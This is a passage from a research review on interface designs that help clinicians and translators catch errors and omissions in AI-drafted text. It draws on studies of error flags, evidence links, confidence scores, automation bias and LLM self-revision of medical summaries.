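Another design links each statement to its evidence and lets the reader judge whether the statement is supported. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for asking questions about research papers, splits an answer into claims and shows matching evidence for each. Its developers compared it with a design modeled on commercial chatbots, in which clicking a highlighted part of the answer shows the source passage.

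*Traceable Text* (2024) links phrases in an AI-written summary to phrases in the source note. Readers answered questions significantly faster with the links. Some started with the summary and looked up details in the note, and three of them followed every link. Two readers used the links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was accurate.

Links can also reveal omissions, because a passage the summary skipped has no link. Two readers noticed that the summary didn't address passages they wanted to understand. But a missing link, like any uncovered passage, is a very weak sign of an error.

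For a clinical note, it seems better to print the relevant transcript line beside a flagged statement than to put it behind a link, which people may not open. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people often ignored links to outside sources, and other research in which they engaged more with evidence built into the page. They also warn that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or point to one that doesn't exist.

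### The clinic note on one screen

Here is how the lisinopril note might look on a screen that combines these designs. The transcript is on one side, the note is on the other, and each row below is a card:

| Card | Source | Note | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Lisinopril 10 mg | Lisinopril 20 mg | Corrects the dose |
| ECG | To be booked | Done | Corrects the note and books the test |
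| Nausea | Not mentioned | Nausea | Deletes it |
| Allergy | Penicillin | Not mentioned | Inserts it under "Allergies" |
| Fever | No fever | Not mentioned | Inserts it in the history |
| Dog | Has a dog | Not mentioned | Dismisses the card |

The screen shows the eight failed lookups on six cards because it pairs the two results for the dose and the two for the ECG.

Deleting is the quickest way to clear a red flag, but it can turn an alteration into an omission. If the doctor deletes "ECG done", the note no longer contains a false statement about the ECG, but it still omits the need to book one. The software should therefore run both a support check and a coverage check after an edit. The support check on the changed text would catch a mistake in the correction, and the coverage check would find the missing ECG booking and put a blue flag on that line of the transcript.

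The software also has to store dismissals. If the doctor keeps nausea in the note because the patient mentioned it in the corridor, the transcript still doesn't support it, and every recheck would flag it. Storing the dismissal with the doctor's reason, such as "heard outside the recording", would prevent this and show later readers where the statement came from. The hospital could also use these decisions as labels when it sets its thresholds.

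The doctor needs to check the note before it goes into the patient's record. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, describes a comparison in which most products required the doctor to copy and paste the note into the record system. Colored flags and links to the transcript could easily get lost when the note is pasted.

### What reviewers miss without flags

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read an AI draft and correct it before signing. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review by having 20 primary care physicians each check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed the errors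 in about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

They were much more confident in the drafts than these results justify. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The errors were a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and two replies that failed to recognize an emergency. In one of these, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Five of the 20 physicians caught it. Some of these errors require medical knowledge to spot, so a tool that only compared the reply with the patient's message would probably miss them. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't measure how many mistakes they would have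 made on their own.

*For the record* cites a study in which human review of notes written by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces visibly wrong words, though, and *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to spot.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem when people checked flawed reasoning written by AI. They often failed to notice missing steps, and the paper suggests this may partly be because readers fill in the gaps themselves. Similarly, a doctor who remembers the penicillin allergy from the visit may not notice that the clinical note leaves it out, but the next doctor to read the note won't have that memory to fill the gap.

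It is also unclear how carefully doctors check their notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners that included 141 users of AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated documents and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better drafts or checked them less carefully. *For the record* reports an average editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations.

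### Did CARE's flags help clinicians?

Bedi and colleagues tested their CARE flags in a small randomized study. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 LLM-written summaries of doctor–patient conversations or hospital notes, and they saw the flags in 37 of the 75 reviews. In every review, they highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary and then edited it. GPT-5's labels determined which omissions and hallucinations counted as real.

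| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result is that the share of omissions brought to the clinician's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. That 79.0% includes every omission CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% that it had not flagged.

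Suppose the clinicians had ignored the flags completely and still found 50.4% of the omissions. If their finds were independent of CARE's, the combined figure would have been:

$$1 - (1 - 0.504)(1 - 0.567) \approx 78.5\%$$

That is almost exactly the reported 79.0%. The result therefore shows that CARE and the clinicians found different omissions, but not that the flags made the clinicians better at finding them.

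The clinicians' own highlights, which are a better test, improved by 9.9 points. All three clinicians improved, though one by only a point. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the flags had no effect, a rise at least this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08).

Clinicians also didn't highlight every omission that CARE correctly flagged; the published figures imply that they highlighted about two thirds. They may have considered the rest unimportant or seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already blue.

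GPT-5 also labeled omissions much more narrowly than the clinicians did. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2% of these matched an omission in GPT-5's labels. The match rate was slightly higher for the sentences CARE flagged, at 17.7%. But the clinicians highlighted 52.2% of the sentences CARE flagged, so many of its apparent false alarms were sentences they considered important and missing. All the omission percentages in the table could change with different labels.

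There is little evidence that the flags led clinicians to correct hallucinations. When CARE was on, the clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences it had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't. If the flags were causing the corrections, we would expect a higher rate for the flagged sentences. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change flagged and unflagged sentences alike.

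The flags also made no measurable difference to omissions in the finished text. When GPT-5 rechecked 70 of the edited summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. This result isn't conclusive because no clinician scored the final summaries, but it is the study's closest measure of what a later reader would receive.

The clinicians were co-authors of the paper, which could have made them more receptive to the flags. They also used an early version of CARE, which flagged 56.7% of omissions. The later version flagged about 89% on the same two kinds of document, so a new study using it might find a larger benefit. A new study should also record whether clinicians accept or dismiss each flag, which this one didn't do.

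### What highlighting does for professional editors

Translation offers a more careful test of highlighting. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts, and the researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations and wrong numbers. Each translator worked with one of four versions:

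- no highlights
- highlights from a detector trained on human error labels
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty
- highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed

The version based on other professionals' edits was meant to show how much a very good detector could help.

Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without. No type of highlight made them consistently faster, and human-made highlights were only modestly better than automatic ones. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors may not be enough to make highlighting useful.

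Most of the translators thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several complained that the highlights were distracting and often marked correct text. Some stopped relying on them after noticing errors that weren't highlighted and went back to checking every sentence.

Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them edited a third less than those who didn't. Sarti and colleagues suggest cultural differences as the reason, but each version had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain much of the difference.

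The kind of text also mattered. Two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than without them on biomedical texts, and two thirds were faster with them on social media posts. The researchers suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while many style errors in social media posts can be fixed quickly. Reviewers of clinical notes might also slow down, although a quotation from the transcript could reduce their searching.

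The editing tool removed a highlight as soon as the translator changed the word, even if the new word was also wrong. This is another reason to recheck the text after edits.

### Confidence scores are hard to interpret

Some interfaces show how confident the AI is rather than what a check found. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this with difficult medical questions. Participants saw an LLM's output either without marks or with its uncertainty marked on single tokens, on relations or on the whole output. They answered 65.7% of the questions correctly without marks and 61.7% to 64.8% with them. Neither accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly. One possible reason is that LLMs' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident.

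Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence ratings and sources slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions such as trust, so it doesn't show whether these cues help people correct a text.

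Their interviews with eight chatbot users are more useful for designing a screen. Some users took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

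A specific message such as "Transcript: 10 mg. Note: 20 mg." shows the doctor what to check, while "70% confidence" could mean several things.

### When a flag is wrong or missing

People can also trust a checker too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A doctor checking a note could similarly delete a true statement because the checker flagged it, though reading a scan is a different task.

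Unflagged errors may be the greater danger. The same paper cites research in which incorrect prompts from cancer-detection software made readers miss cancers that they had caught without it. If a checker flags three statements in a note, the user may assume that the others are correct. This matters most for omissions, because current detectors miss many of them.

Withholding an AI's output can also affect users' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied how 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions with an AI's help. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions partly restored the clinicians' accuracy. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat patients who needed treatment. This increase appeared only among clinicians new to AI.

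Some of them may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and a note without flags could give the same impression. The screen could reduce this risk by listing what the software checked, such as medicines, doses and allergies, and warning that other facts may be missing.

Too many unhelpful flags cause alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore all of them. CARE's clinicians saw about 21 omission flags per review that GPT-5 labeled as false. Each clinician took part in only two sessions, too few to show how they would treat the flags after several months. The translators' main task lasted only two weeks, but some had already stopped relying on the highlights.

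Showing users the most serious flags first should help. The census by Fox and colleagues suggests starting with allergies and medicines, invented patient details, and physical examinations recorded for telephone visits.

### Having a model make the corrections

A model can also revise its own text without a human reviewer. Seethakantha and colleagues tested this on patient summaries written by a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B:

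1. A detector looks for unsupported content in the summary.
2. The LLM receives the flagged passages and rewrites them, with instructions to keep the supported content.
3. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a set number of rounds.

They tried two detectors, MedCat and an LLM with instructions describing types of hallucination. Clinicians then counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary:

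| Revision | All hallucinations | Contradictions of the source | Unsupported conditions | Unsupported medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Without a detector | 31 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Guided by MedCat | 25 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Guided by the LLM detector | 22 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The LLM detector lowered the total most, by 24%. Without a detector, revision removed six contradictions but left more unsupported conditions and medicines than before. Unsupported medicines also increased with MedCat. These counts are small, but they suggest that a model can add new errors while fixing old ones. For example, a model that corrected the lisinopril dose to "10 mg every morning" would fix the number but might invent the time of day.

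Revision could also remove true statements and so create omissions, which the clinicians didn't count. The clinicians' average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.95 with the LLM detector, so the revised summaries probably kept most of their useful content. But a summary can be relevant overall and still omit a patient's allergy. The paper cites earlier work in which repeated revision removed important content or introduced new hallucinations.

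A stronger model might revise better, but it wouldn't necessarily start with fewer errors. GPT-5's unrevised summaries had 36 hallucinations in the same test, compared with 29 for the small Llama model.

There is no direct comparison between this method and human correction. CARE's clinicians changed about half of the hallucinated sentences they reviewed, more than the 24% reduction here, but the documents differed and changing a sentence doesn't always correct it. Both approaches left many errors in place.

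A model could instead suggest a correction and leave the decision to the doctor. Sarti and colleagues propose testing highlights paired with suggested edits, which would also show the editor why a passage was marked. For the clinic note, the card could offer "lisinopril 10 mg" beside the transcript line that supports it. That would save typing, but given how often the radiologists followed wrong suggestions, some doctors would probably accept wrong corrections too. The software should therefore recheck accepted suggestions as it would the doctor's own edits.
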